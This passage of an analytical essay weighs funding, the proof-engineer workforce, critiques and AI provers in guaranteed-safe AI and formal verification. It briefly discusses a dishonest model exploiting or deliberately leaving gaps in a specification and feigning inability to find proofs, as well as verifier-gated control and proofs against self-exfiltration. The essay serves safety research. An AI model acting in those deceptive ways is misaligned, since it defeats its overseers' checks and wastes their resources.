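Developers' work on formal reasoning causes a bigger problem for the arithmetic, because the same spending can count on both sides of the comparison. In 2024, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a system called AlphaProof to solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems by writing proofs in Lean. Google paid for AlphaProof as frontier research, but it also belongs in the wide count, as Harmonic's prover does.

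One way to avoid counting it twice is to move it. If F is a developer's research spending, S is the yearly funding for a count, and x is the part of F that belongs in the count, the ratio becomes

(F − x) ÷ (S + x).

Moving x hardly changes the top of the fraction, because F is so large, but it can greatly increase the bottom. If OpenAI had spent 1% of its 2025 research budget, or $192 million, on AI that proves important software secure, the developer's side would fall only from $19.2 billion to $19.0 billion. The middle count would rise from $23–110 million to $215–302 million, and the ratio would drop from 170–840 to 63–88.

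One percent of one developer's budget could therefore change the estimate more than most of the uncertainty about public funding does. The 1% is only an illustration, and neither OpenAI nor Google has published a figure to replace it.

Even with full access to the accounts, the right value of x would be debatable, because a general model learns to write proofs partly from the same training that teaches it to write programs and answer questions. Including a share of that training's whole cost would make x very large. The alternative, which fits the rule of classifying money by its purpose, is to count only what the developer would have saved by leaving formal reasoning out, such as the computing for extra training on Lean proofs and the pay of the people who work on it. This method gives a much smaller x.

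Some of the programmes' money also goes to the developers. If each of ARIA's eight cybersecurity teams spent its whole computing budget of up to £1.6 million on frontier models, developers would receive up to £13 million ($17 million) from ARIA. They would record it as revenue, and the computing behind it as a cost of serving customers. The ratios above exclude computing for customers, so they count this money only once, as ARIA's spending.

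## The formal-methods workforce and the machine-learning talent pool

ARIA's eight cybersecurity teams probably employ 16 to 32 people in total, and even that many may be hard to find. Kleppmann thinks "maybe a few hundred" people in the world can write proofs like those for seL4, though he calls this a wild guess. If there are 300, the eight teams need between 5% and 11% of them. A larger budget would then mostly let projects hire people away from each other, at least until the field had trained more.

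### Who belongs in the count

A proof engineer can write machine-checked proofs about real software or hardware, usually in a proof assistant. Many more people use automated checkers, such as model checkers, which explore every state that a system can reach. *Formal Methods in Industry*, by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, explains that the user of a model checker only has to supply a description of the system and a property it should have, then push a button. The tool either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, which shows step by step how the system could violate it. Proof assistants complete some proofs automatically, but other proofs need a lot of help from the user, who also has to know which earlier results to build on.

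Two traffic lights with three colours each have only nine combinations, so a model checker can check them all. A sorting program might receive too many different lists to check this way, so someone usually has to find a proof by induction instead. Few people can find such proofs for thousands of lines of code.

Automated checkers are well established in some industries. ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips, model-checks the specified behaviour of its machines and generates code from the same models. Amazon Web Services (AWS) verifies properties that hold for every user, network and storage configuration in its cloud. AWS customers benefit from these checks without knowing any logic, so the number of users of formal methods depends heavily on who counts as one. It seems sensible to count only people who write the properties or run the tools.

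Hardware verification engineers look for faults in chip designs before manufacture, mostly by simulation and partly with formal tools. Academic researchers develop the logics and algorithms behind these formal tools, and some never verify a product. Mathematicians who use Lean write machine-checked proofs about mathematics rather than programs.

| Group | Rough number worldwide | Basis |
|---|---|---|
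| Proof engineers | 300 to 1,000 | Kleppmann's guess at the low end, and contributors to proof libraries as a guide to the high end |
| Mathematicians who use Lean | 500 to 2,000 | More than 500 contributors to Lean's mathematics library, plus an allowance for people who use it without contributing |
| Academic researchers in formal methods | 3,000 to 5,000 | About 1,000 authors a year submit to one leading conference; assumes three to five times as many across the field |
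| Hardware engineers who use formal tools | 4,000 to 10,000 | Assumes 5% of roughly 80,000 computer hardware engineers in the US, and up to 6,000 people elsewhere |
| Software engineers who use automated checkers | Thousands, perhaps tens of thousands | Use across many industries, with no census |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the last three rows depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The groups also overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

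### Whether "a few hundred" is right

Kleppmann's guess of a few hundred people looks too low, judging by the number of contributors to proof libraries. More than 500 people have contributed to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and about 500 have written for the Archive of Formal Proofs, a similar collection for Isabelle. Even with some overlap, that makes around 1,000 people who have written machine-checked proofs, not counting Rocq users.

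But many of those contributors wrote about pure mathematics, and some added a single result as students and then left the field. Besides fluency in a proof assistant, verifying a kernel requires a mathematical model of the C language and of how the processor uses memory, and the team has to keep an enormous proof consistent while the code changes. Plausibly a few hundred people could do that now, and probably several times as many could learn to within a year or so.

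Employers point to a similar range. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* suggests 16 organisations where a funder could look for staff. Nine are established employers, among them Galois, SRI, NASA, Apple and AWS, and seven are young companies such as Harmonic and Theorem. If they employed an average of 20 proof engineers each, they would account for 320 people, without any university groups. The average is only an assumption, since these organisations don't publish such a figure. AWS is clearly a serious employer, however. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, is a vice-president there as well as chief architect of the non-profit that develops Lean, according to Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*

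People who want to use formal methods agree that specialists are scarce, but they don't say whether there are, for example, 300 proof engineers or 1,000. *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* (Miyazono, 2025) gives the shortage as one reason formal verification has spread slowly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, observes that few software engineers have been able to use the tools.

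### The size of the machine-learning field

The two fields can be compared by the number of submissions to a leading conference in each, NeurIPS for machine learning and the International Conference on Computer Aided Verification (CAV) for formal methods. Figures from 2023 are more useful here than recent ones, because AI has since made papers much easier to write.

| Measure | Machine learning | Formal methods | Ratio |
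|---|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted, 2023 | 12,343 (NeurIPS) | 261 (CAV) | 47 to 1 |
| Papers accepted, 2023 | 3,218 (NeurIPS) | 67 (CAV) | 48 to 1 |
| Researchers, rough estimate | 100,000 | 3,000 to 5,000 | 20 to 33 to 1 |

The first two ratios agree because both conferences accepted about 26% of submissions, so the second adds little independent evidence. Both ratios may exaggerate the gap, because machine-learning researchers publish mostly at a few huge conferences while formal-methods researchers spread their work over many small ones.

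The estimate of 100,000 machine-learning researchers starts from a count by Element AI, a Canadian company, of 22,400 people who published at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018. NeurIPS received about 4,900 submissions that year and about 21,600 in 2025, or 4.4 times as many. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, it reached about 100,000. The true number is probably lower, because researchers now tend to submit more papers each. The estimate leaves out the far larger group of engineers who build products with machine learning but don't publish.

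Proof engineers are much rarer than formal-methods researchers as a whole. By these estimates, there are between 100 and 330 machine-learning researchers for every proof engineer.

The gap in people is still smaller than the gap in money. In 2025, OpenAI alone spent 49 to 190 times as much on research as the yearly funding in the wide count, while the whole machine-learning field has perhaps 20 to 50 times as many researchers as formal methods. Computing explains much of the difference, because it takes a large share of a frontier developer's research budget and traditional proof work needs very little.

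AI safety is also a small field. Stephen McAleese, who tracks its growth, estimated in 2025 that it had the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 in other roles, such as policy. Its technical workforce is therefore about the same size as the pool of proof engineers. Guaranteed-safe AI needs people who understand both fields, and applying it to a power grid also requires someone who understands power grids.

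Funding gives a rough idea of how many people now work on the framework itself. By the narrow count, the framework receives between $11 million and $27 million a year. If one person costs $200,000 a year, including equipment and university overheads, that money supports between 55 and 135 people. The real number may be lower, because some of the money pays for computing and software.

### How much code 300 people could verify

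The seL4 proof remains the usual yardstick for how much labour verification takes. When the team finished it in 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C. By Kleppmann's account, the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, which is 23 lines of proof and about half a day's work for each line of C. (The kernel and its proofs have since grown, which explains the larger figures that people often quote.) The rate was

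8,700 lines ÷ 20 person-years = 435 lines per person-year.

At that rate, 300 people could verify

435 × 300 = 130,500 lines a year.

Linux passed 40 million lines of code in early 2025. Verifying all of it would take 300 people more than 300 years, even if they gave up teaching, writing papers and all other work. They would never finish if Linux kept growing at its pace over the previous decade, when it roughly doubled in size. It added about 2 million lines a year, 15 times as many as they could verify.

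The seL4 rate may be too pessimistic, because nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and methods that later projects can reuse. Dividing by the other 11 gives about 790 lines per person-year, at which rate 300 people could verify Linux in about 170 years if it stopped growing. But the seL4 team designed its kernel to be small and easy to verify, which Linux's developers did not aim for, and a proof about one part of Linux may depend on the behaviour of many others.

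Nobody needs a proof of all 40 million lines, though. Much of Linux consists of drivers for devices that any one computer doesn't have, and HACMS protected a helicopter without verifying the Linux system on board. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project that targets only about 1,200 lines of Linux, which carry out the handshake in WireGuard, a program for private network connections. In the handshake, two computers establish who they are and agree on secret keys. Galois and Math Inc will try to prove that the code follows the protocol and is memory-safe. RAND, an American research institute, is funding the project.

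At the seL4 rate, verifying 1,200 lines by hand would take about 2.8 person-years, so the same 300 people could verify more than 100 components of that size every year. That would make a real difference to security if they chose the components well. The workforce is far too small to verify whole operating systems, but it is perhaps large enough to protect their most exposed parts.

The same arithmetic applies to ARIA's cybersecurity projects. If the eight teams have 16 to 32 people in total, working for the 15 months from September 2026 to November 2027, they have 20 to 40 person-years between them. That is enough to verify one or two kernels the size of seL4 by hand. ARIA must be counting on AI to make the teams much more productive, which is why it allows such large computing budgets.

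Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one formal-methods specialist used AI to verify a whole system, from application to chip design, in five weeks. The capacity figures above describe what people can do without AI, so they are a useful baseline but no longer a forecast of how much verification the workforce can do.

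### Why the pool stays small

Learning formal methods takes years. Kleppmann says the work requires PhD-level training, partly because each proof assistant has its own obscure knowledge that people learn mainly by using the tool.

Doctorates can enlarge the pool only slowly. Suppose there are 300 proof engineers, each works in the field for ten years, and 30 people join every year to replace the 30 who leave. If funders double the number of doctoral places today, nothing changes for about five years, until the first larger group graduates. The pool then grows by 30 people a year and reaches 600 about 15 years from now. Safeguarded AI ends in 2027, so it has to find people who already have most of the skills.

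There have also been few formal-methods jobs to train for. For most software, bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would remove them. As Kleppmann points out, much of the cost of bugs also falls on users rather than on the company that wrote the software, so a company may skip verification even where society as a whole would gain from it. Ter Beek and colleagues cite an estimate that poor software quality cost the US $2.41 trillion in 2022, including $607 billion for finding and fixing bugs. The total suggests how large the benefit of formal methods could be, but they could prevent only part of the loss and would themselves cost money.

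Chipmakers have to pay for their own design mistakes. In 1994 Intel set aside $475 million to replace Pentium processors that sometimes divided numbers incorrectly. A company can't correct a chip's circuits with a download, so chipmakers have good reason to verify designs before manufacture. That is probably why formal tools are more common in hardware than in ordinary software. The same reasoning suggests that making software companies liable for more of the damage their bugs cause could create more jobs for proof engineers than a fellowship would.

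Universities could also teach formal methods earlier. Ter Beek and colleagues want the subject to be a separate topic in undergraduate computer science. They argue that it teaches abstract thinking, and that students who learn it write better programs because they think about correctness as they go. Nearly all of these researchers work in the field, so their support is unsurprising. They also cite testimony from satisfied companies, which leaves out companies that tried formal methods and gave up. The proposal would probably increase the number of people who can use a model checker more than the number who can verify a kernel, but students are unlikely to choose a doctorate in formal verification if they have never heard of it.

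Academic careers discourage large proofs in particular. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* describes researchers' fear of any proof that might take a doctoral student more than a year, because the student might never finish the paper. The seL4 proof took twenty times that much work. Students can publish more reliably on problems that a computer can solve automatically, so few work on proofs about large, real systems.

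Leaders are harder to find than staff. The essay sorts possible leaders by seniority, and each group has a drawback. The most eminent people are almost impossible to hire quickly. Successful mid-career professors would be the best choice, but they have teaching duties and students who depend on them. New professors would risk their chance of a permanent post. Doctoral students are more available but lack experience and contacts. Many senior researchers are also sceptical of AI, and some worry that a rushed AI project would damage their reputation. ARIA has done unusually well in hiring a leader, since its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, is in the essay's most eminent group.

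The essay suggests that a funder could offer a professor's university a donation in return for flexibility over tenure. That might work for a handful of people, but the university would lose a teacher, which might reduce the supply of students a few years later.

Another response is to reduce the need for experts. Shull asks how to make formal methods intelligible to developers and decision-makers, "not just to PhDs". His draft strategy for the Pentagon sets out five levels of assurance, and only the top two need the kind of models and proofs that a proof engineer writes. He thinks many military programmes could benefit from the first three alone. Guaranteed-safe AI can't make much use of this approach, because the framework always requires a proof against a world model.

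### Whether AI companies take people away or bring them in

OpenAI's share-based pay averages about $1.5 million per employee, which might draw people who can write proofs away from universities. No public data tracks where proof engineers go, and the individual cases are hard to interpret. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* mentions that Jacob Tsimerman, the mathematician whose planned institute has a grant from Coefficient Giving, joined OpenAI to work on AI safety. His move shifted some of his time from pure mathematics to AI safety.

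Collaboration may matter as much as recruitment. Anthropic worked with Theorem on its 123 libraries. Nickolai Zeldovich, who led research on verified file systems at MIT, and Dino Distefano, who co-founded a program-analysis company that Facebook bought, are among the authors. People with their experience could probably have found interesting work anywhere, but a frontier developer could offer them a model and enough computing power to attempt proofs on a scale no university group could afford.

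New companies are adding to the demand. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) notes that the number of formal-verification start-ups has risen sharply in the past year and that leading developers of AI coding tools now talk about the subject. In the short run these companies compete for the same few hundred people, so they raise pay without adding much capacity. Over five or ten years, higher pay should attract more students to the field and keep more of them in it. Public programmes would benefit from that larger workforce, but a programme ending in 2027 will mostly face the short-run competition for staff.

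Public funders may be better able to compete for talent than their total budgets suggest. After the maximum spending on computing, a typical ARIA cybersecurity award leaves about £1.4 million for two to four people over 15 months, or between £280,000 and £560,000 per person per year. That money must also cover overheads and equipment, and university pay scales may prevent a team from offering the rest as salary. But it is far more than an ordinary academic's pay, so a small team may well be limited by university rules rather than by ARIA's budget. Matching the shares that frontier developers offer would be harder.

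Interesting problems can also bring people back to formal methods. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project that involves Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL and receives funding from ARIA's cybersecurity call. Fuzzing means testing a program with large numbers of random or unexpected inputs. As the title suggests, a specialist in testing can return to formal methods once AI makes proofs less laborious. Retraining such a specialist takes months, compared with years for a new doctorate.

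Keystone also shows that this work requires a mix of skills. The team wants to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once on shared chips. A fault could let one customer see another's data or let an attacker shut down the service. The software saves time and memory in several ways, such as storing the results for the opening of a prompt and reusing them when another prompt starts the same way. The team has to prove that the software still produces the results required by a much simpler mathematical description. That takes people who understand proof assistants and people who understand how AI companies run their models, and the second group are the engineers whom frontier developers pay most to keep.

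## Whether a smaller budget means guaranteed-safe AI must fall behind

Frontier developers have far more money and staff than anyone working on guaranteed-safe AI, so it is tempting to conclude that the approach must fall behind. That conclusion needs more than a large ratio. It rests on three premises:

1. People will adopt guaranteed-safe AI in place of unconstrained AI only if it is about as useful.
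2. How useful an AI system is depends mainly on how much money goes into computing and staff.
3. Guaranteed-safe AI cannot borrow capability that others have paid for.

If all three are true, the approach falls behind. The claim about borrowing is the weakest, but the other two also need qualifying.

### Where buyers would accept a less capable system

A company that can rent one general model to draft contracts, answer customers and fix software has little reason to pay for a verified controller that does a single job. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks what fraction of economically valuable work anyone could formally verify, and how to write a sound model of human psychology. The fraction is probably small, because much office work is done in natural language, which Ammann considers too open-ended to specify.

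In some fields, however, operators won't use an AI system without a guarantee. Ammann aims the revised ARIA programme at such fields, including grid balancing, supply chains and the design of clinical trials, and expects benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. In these fields, a verified system competes with existing software and human operators, so it doesn't have to match a frontier model.

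Assurance can also win where both kinds of AI are allowed. Suppose an unconstrained controller saves a grid operator £100 million a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing a £5 billion blackout. A verified controller saves only £60 million, but its chance of causing the blackout is 0.01%. Their expected yearly values are

unconstrained: £100 million − (0.01 × £5,000 million) = £50 million;

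verified: £60 million − (0.0001 × £5,000 million) = £59.5 million.

The less capable controller is the better purchase if the operator pays the full cost of the blackout. If customers and other businesses bear nine-tenths of that cost, the operator's figures become £95 million and almost £60 million, so it buys the unconstrained controller. Liability rules could therefore affect demand for verified AI more than a larger research budget would.

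A defender of the premise could reply that power grids and clinical trials are niches, and that ARIA originally hoped for a much bigger result, an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The premise looks right for that goal, because a country that accepted the restriction and had much less useful AI would worry about rivals that had not accepted it. Guaranteed-safe AI could therefore succeed in grid control and still fail to replace unconstrained general-purpose AI.

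### What money buys

There is good evidence that spending more on computing makes models more capable. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls steadily as its developer trains it with more computing. When nothing else limits the model, the error is roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing, so a developer with 100 times as much computing would reach an error about 21% lower. A difference of that size can determine whether a model completes a long task.

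The same formula shows diminishing returns, because each further 21% cut needs another hundredfold increase in computing. Spending is also an imperfect guide to capability because ideas spread, so a follower can skip many of the experiments that a leader paid for. MiniMax trains its own models on a small fraction of OpenAI's budget.

Guaranteed-safe AI also benefits because checking a proof usually takes far less computation than finding it. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with ten plausible choices at each. A blind search might have to try 10²⁰ sequences, while a checker only has to go through 20 steps. Much of a frontier developer's money goes toward a prover that guesses better. The checker can stay small, and a university group can afford to build and run one.

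Checking is harder for the certificates that Ammann proposes for learned controllers, because the checker has to confirm that a certificate works in every state the system might reach. A simple checker might divide the range of each variable into 100 parts. Two variables would then give 10,000 combinations to check and six would give a trillion, and a national power grid has far more than six variables. More computing won't overcome that growth, so researchers need ways to break the system into parts, check each one, and combine the results. This is one reason ARIA has funded so much pure mathematics.

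Although checking is cheap, someone still has to build the world model by finding out how the hospital's battery behaves and what the staff need from it. The premise is therefore largely true of general-purpose models, but guaranteed-safe AI depends more on mathematical ideas and on people who know the field.

### Borrowing a frontier model

The framework already treats the AI as an untrusted proposer, so a project could rent a frontier model for that role. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that this can work. If the verifier accepts none of the model's proposals, a trusted backup supplies a replacement, which the verifier also checks, so every action that takes effect has passed the verifier. The proof assumes that the verifier is exact and that the backup always has an acceptable action available. The system also uses a learned estimate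 of each action's value, but even large errors in that estimate don't make the system unsafe, because the safety check doesn't use it.

A better model still makes the system more useful. If the verifier accepts a share *a* of the model's proposals, each worth *v*, and a backup action is worth *b*, the average value of a decision is

*a* × *v* + (1 − *a*) × *b*.

Suppose an accepted proposal is worth £100 and a backup action £10. Replacing a model whose proposals are accepted half the time with one whose proposals are accepted 90% of the time raises the average from £55 to £91 without changing the safety guarantee. A small project can get this improvement by renting next year's model, without funding the research behind it. ARIA was counting on something similar when it stopped looking for its own machine-learning team.

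A smaller budget therefore doesn't mean guaranteed-safe AI must fall behind, but a project that uses a company's model depends on that company. The first problem is that the company could raise its prices. Computing may take about half of a typical ARIA cybersecurity award, so if prices doubled, the same work could leave nothing for staff.

Access to frontier models is another problem. ARIA's *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025), the call for the cancelled machine-learning award, describes a secure facility that would contain frontier AI while it produced narrower applications with guarantees. To contain a model, a team needs its own copy or control of the computers it runs on. A team that rents a model over the internet controls only what it does with the answers, and the developer can change the model, withdraw it or refuse certain requests. Openly available models would make a team less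 dependent on developers for price and access, though the team would give up whatever lead the closed models had.

Honesty is the hardest to deal with. A sound verifier rejects false proofs, so a dishonest model can't get a plan accepted just by claiming it is safe. But it could look for plans that exploit gaps in the specification. In the hospital example, a model with harmful aims could search for a plan that overheats the battery, which the specification doesn't rule out. A more capable model would be better at finding such plans, so borrowing more capability also makes every omission more dangerous.

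The danger is greater if the same model helped write the specification, because it could have left the gap deliberately. Asking another AI to review the specification may not help much. *AI Security Priorities* warns that agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots, so it recommends human review, hardware limits or formal verification over having agents review each other. A model could also pretend it can't find a proof, which would waste the project's time and money but wouldn't make an unsafe plan pass.

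### Whether anyone can model the physical world

If everything depends on the world model and the specification, the field may not need a bigger budget. Andrew Dickson argues that adequate world models for the most important AI threats are out of reach in the near term. Ammann considers his essay one of the two most substantive critiques.

Like Hatfield-Dodds, Dickson stresses the gap between what a proof covers and what happens in the world. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA's engineers verified that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so perfect software would lower the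 failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Self-driving cars are better evidence that money is not the main limit. Their developers have had large budgets and strong reasons to prevent crashes. They formally verify parts of their systems, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

Biology looks even harder. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may affect it for years. The starting data would also be enormous. Google's map of a millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain mapped in the same detail would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

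Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the framework paper, thinks objections like these set too high a standard. When Hatfield-Dodds raised similar doubts, Omohundro replied with the example of a machine that makes DNA. A biosafety board can list the permitted sequences, and the machine's gatekeeper can block everything else. The specification then only requires checking each request against the list, so nobody has to predict what a sequence would do to a human body.

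This reply is strong because it replaces a model of the human body with a model of one machine. But a researcher with a harmless new sequence must wait for the board, and no proof covers the board's judgement. Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the actual machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Omohundro accepts that guarding against physical attacks requires models of the device and proofs that go beyond today's practice.

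Dickson also says that most advocates believe in failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé objects that this misdescribes *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which allows a specification to set a limit on the probability of harm. That makes the aim more realistic, but the limit is only as reliable as the model it depends on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which favours this research, acknowledges that sound abstractions of physical laws are still hard to construct.

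Learning the model from data is one way forward. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* cites research in which the learned model has a measurable abstraction error, meaning a known limit on how far the simplified model departs from the system it represents. A small error can still add up. If the model's probabilities are wrong by at most δ at each step, the true risk after T steps can exceed the proven risk by as much as

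T × δ.

A controller that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps a year. To keep the extra risk below 1%, δ must be below about 0.00000002, which is far more precise than most measurements of physical equipment. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that all the errors push in the dangerous direction. Engineers can avoid relying on it by using wide ranges, as in the battery example, but this rules out some useful plans.

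An accurate model isn't enough either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, explains that mistakes can also come from the system's observations, its memory, or how it evaluates and carries out plans. A perfect model of the battery would not help if the charge sensor gave a false reading.

Theory doesn't settle the dispute. One defence of the framework uses Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that any safety property a system really has must have a proof. By that theorem, any statement that is true in every interpretation of a set of axioms can be proved from them. But the theorem doesn't provide axioms that describe a power grid, or guarantee that a proof will be short enough to find.

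*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues in the other direction. Above some level of complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces a behaviour, any fixed verifier will fail to certify some behaviour that obeys the rules, however much computing power it has. This limits what more money can achieve, but it doesn't make a gatekeeper unsafe. A gatekeeper can reject whatever it can't verify, though this means rejecting some good plans.

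Dickson's case is convincing for human bodies and minds, where no plausible budget would produce an adequate model soon. It is weaker for a DNA machine with a list, or for a power grid, where engineers understand the physics well. Building a good grid model takes sensors, data and years of expert work, so a small budget could hold back the research there.

### Proofs about the neural network itself

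Quinn Dougherty, who writes the field's newsletter, has a different objection, about the amount of computation required. Instead of checking what an AI proposes, researchers could try to prove that the neural network itself behaves well. Dougherty regards this as a dead end, based largely on *Compact Proofs*, a 2024 paper by Gross and colleagues. They proved facts about very small language-model networks performing a toy task, and the computation needed for the proofs grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width.

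At that rate, a network 100 times as wide costs nearly a million times as much to verify. OpenAI's 2025 research budget was about 840 times Safeguarded AI's average annual budget, but if the cost grows as the cube of the width, that much more money would pay for verifying a network only 9.4 times as wide. The developer would also need new proofs each time it retrained the model.

Omohundro agrees that this isn't practical for today's large models, and gives it as the reason for using gatekeepers, so the objection rules out a method the framework doesn't need. Omohundro and Dougherty disagree more about what a gatekeeper can achieve. Omohundro wants to close the gap between the specification and the world, while Dougherty expects it to remain. Dougherty values proofs mainly for securing the software that AI runs on and for a "box" that lets an AI affect the world only through code it has proved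 correct.

Dougherty is optimistic mainly about pure functions, code that turns an input into an output and does nothing else. Dougherty thinks specifying code that changes files, sends messages or moves machinery is very far off. That looks too pessimistic for software, since seL4 has many such effects and HACMS used it to protect a helicopter. The pessimism is more reasonable for mechanical engineering, where Dougherty expects a powerful optimiser to exploit gaps in the specification.

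Commenters on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* are similarly split. One critic calls it "risible" to claim that anyone could specify and verify non-trivial safety properties, and says monitoring a running system would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second point is mistaken, because monitoring is meant to detect conditions the guarantee doesn't cover. Another commenter thinks most of the plan is too immature to help soon, but that the work on software security is worth keeping.

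### How experts rank the field

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI safety and security research from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. The importance rating measured how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion of damage. The tractability rating measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey ranks each area by multiplying its average importance and tractability ratings.

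| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 45 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 54 |
| Control theory for AI safety | 3.09 | 2.60 | 72 |

The eleven people who rated formal verification of AI systems thought, on average, that success would be fairly important, but they were close to neutral about what $10 million would achieve. Safeguarded AI spends more than four times that in an average two years. A low score could mean either that the problem needs much more money or that money wouldn't solve it, and the survey doesn't show which. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's wording disadvantages long-term and expensive research.

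The area closest to the framework is verifiable and robust AI architectures, whose description cites the framework paper. It produced the widest disagreement in the survey. Only one set of 12 answers fits the published average and variance of its tractability ratings: five people strongly agreed that $10 million would bring significant progress, one agreed, two were neutral, one disagreed and three strongly disagreed. The average of 3.33 is close to neutral, although eight of the 12 specialists held strong views on opposite sides.

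A difference of a few places in the ranking means little, because the sample is small and only about a tenth of the people invited took part. Specialists also mostly rated areas they knew well, so some may have been rating their own research.

*AI Security Priorities*, the 2026 agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, based on a workshop of 14 experts. It leaves verification out of its ten most cost-effective priorities. The agenda calculates cost-effectiveness as

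importance ÷ (effort × (number of existing projects + 1)).

Verification scored 0.03. The top score, 2.29, went to an online collection of security guidance, even though the experts rated verification four times as important. Seven other experts estimated effort, which includes coordination and organisational difficulty as well as money. Several of the most important priorities scored just as low as verification, including rules for what AI agents may do, which ranked third in importance.

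The agenda covers a narrower task than the survey. The agenda's experts rated work on provably preventing specific actions by an AI, such as copying itself out of a company's computers. One proposed project would prove that an agent can't send more than a set amount of data to outside networks, which requires a model of the network but not of the AI or the human body. This narrower scope may partly explain why verification scored well on importance, though the two panels used different scales and lists, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The agenda discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that could benefit from this recommendation.

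Both groups were more positive about the value of success than about what a limited effort would achieve. That is a reason to doubt that a small extra grant would transform the field, but it is little evidence that the field must fall behind for lack of money. Testing that would require asking the same experts what they expected from $100 million or $1 billion, and neither group was asked.

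## Whether AI provers can make up for the shortage of proof engineers

Working by hand, 300 proof engineers could verify about 130,000 lines of code a year, while Linux alone grows by about 2 million. AI provers, models that write proofs for a machine to check, could raise that output without waiting for universities to train more people. How much they help depends on how much of the work still needs a person.

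### How the model and the checker work together

Suppose an engineer wants a program that copies incoming messages into a 100-byte space in memory. An attacker could send a longer message and overwrite whatever lies beyond the space. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The engineer approves a specification: whatever message arrives, the program never writes outside the 100 bytes.
2. The model writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification.
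3. The checker goes through the proof and stops at a step that doesn't follow. Its error message gives the missing fact, which is that the message is at most 100 bytes long.
4. The model looks for that fact and finds that nothing in the program limits the length. It adds a line that rejects longer messages, and a matching step in the proof.
5. The checker accepts the new version, or returns another error and the model tries again.

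Here the error led the model to a real bug. Often the program is fine and only the proof needs more work.

*Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) describes LemmaNet, a prover for C programs. The paper leaves the language model out of the list of things a user has to trust, because a sound checker accepts only valid proofs.

The user does have to trust the checker. The creator of Lean acknowledges that AI agents have become very good at finding bugs in its checker (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and users can run a proof through all of them. Claude wrote one of the four and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official checker checked the consistency proof. But a false proof would now have to get past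 several separately written programs, which is much less likely than getting past one.

Adding more checkers will not catch a wrong specification. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. That mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. For example, if the statement accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 2, no number would qualify and a trivial proof would pass.

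### What AI has proved about software

In 2026, Claude wrote a complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic says people had expected this to take years.

The standard tests for software verification are becoming too easy for AI provers. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) tested a prover on five sets of verified-programming problems in Lean, three on single functions and two on whole code repositories. The prover had the best score on all five sets and reached 100% on two.

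High scores on such tests don't show whether AI can verify an operating system. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) notes that earlier tests for Rocq leave out concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once, and almost all reasoning about memory that those parts share. Both make real systems hard to verify. For example, two parts that are each correct can still fail together if one frees memory while the other is using it.

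The results on real software are better evidence. Anthropic and Theorem worked on the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which is what a processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They started from the libraries' existing fuzzing tests, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Software converted the tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail.

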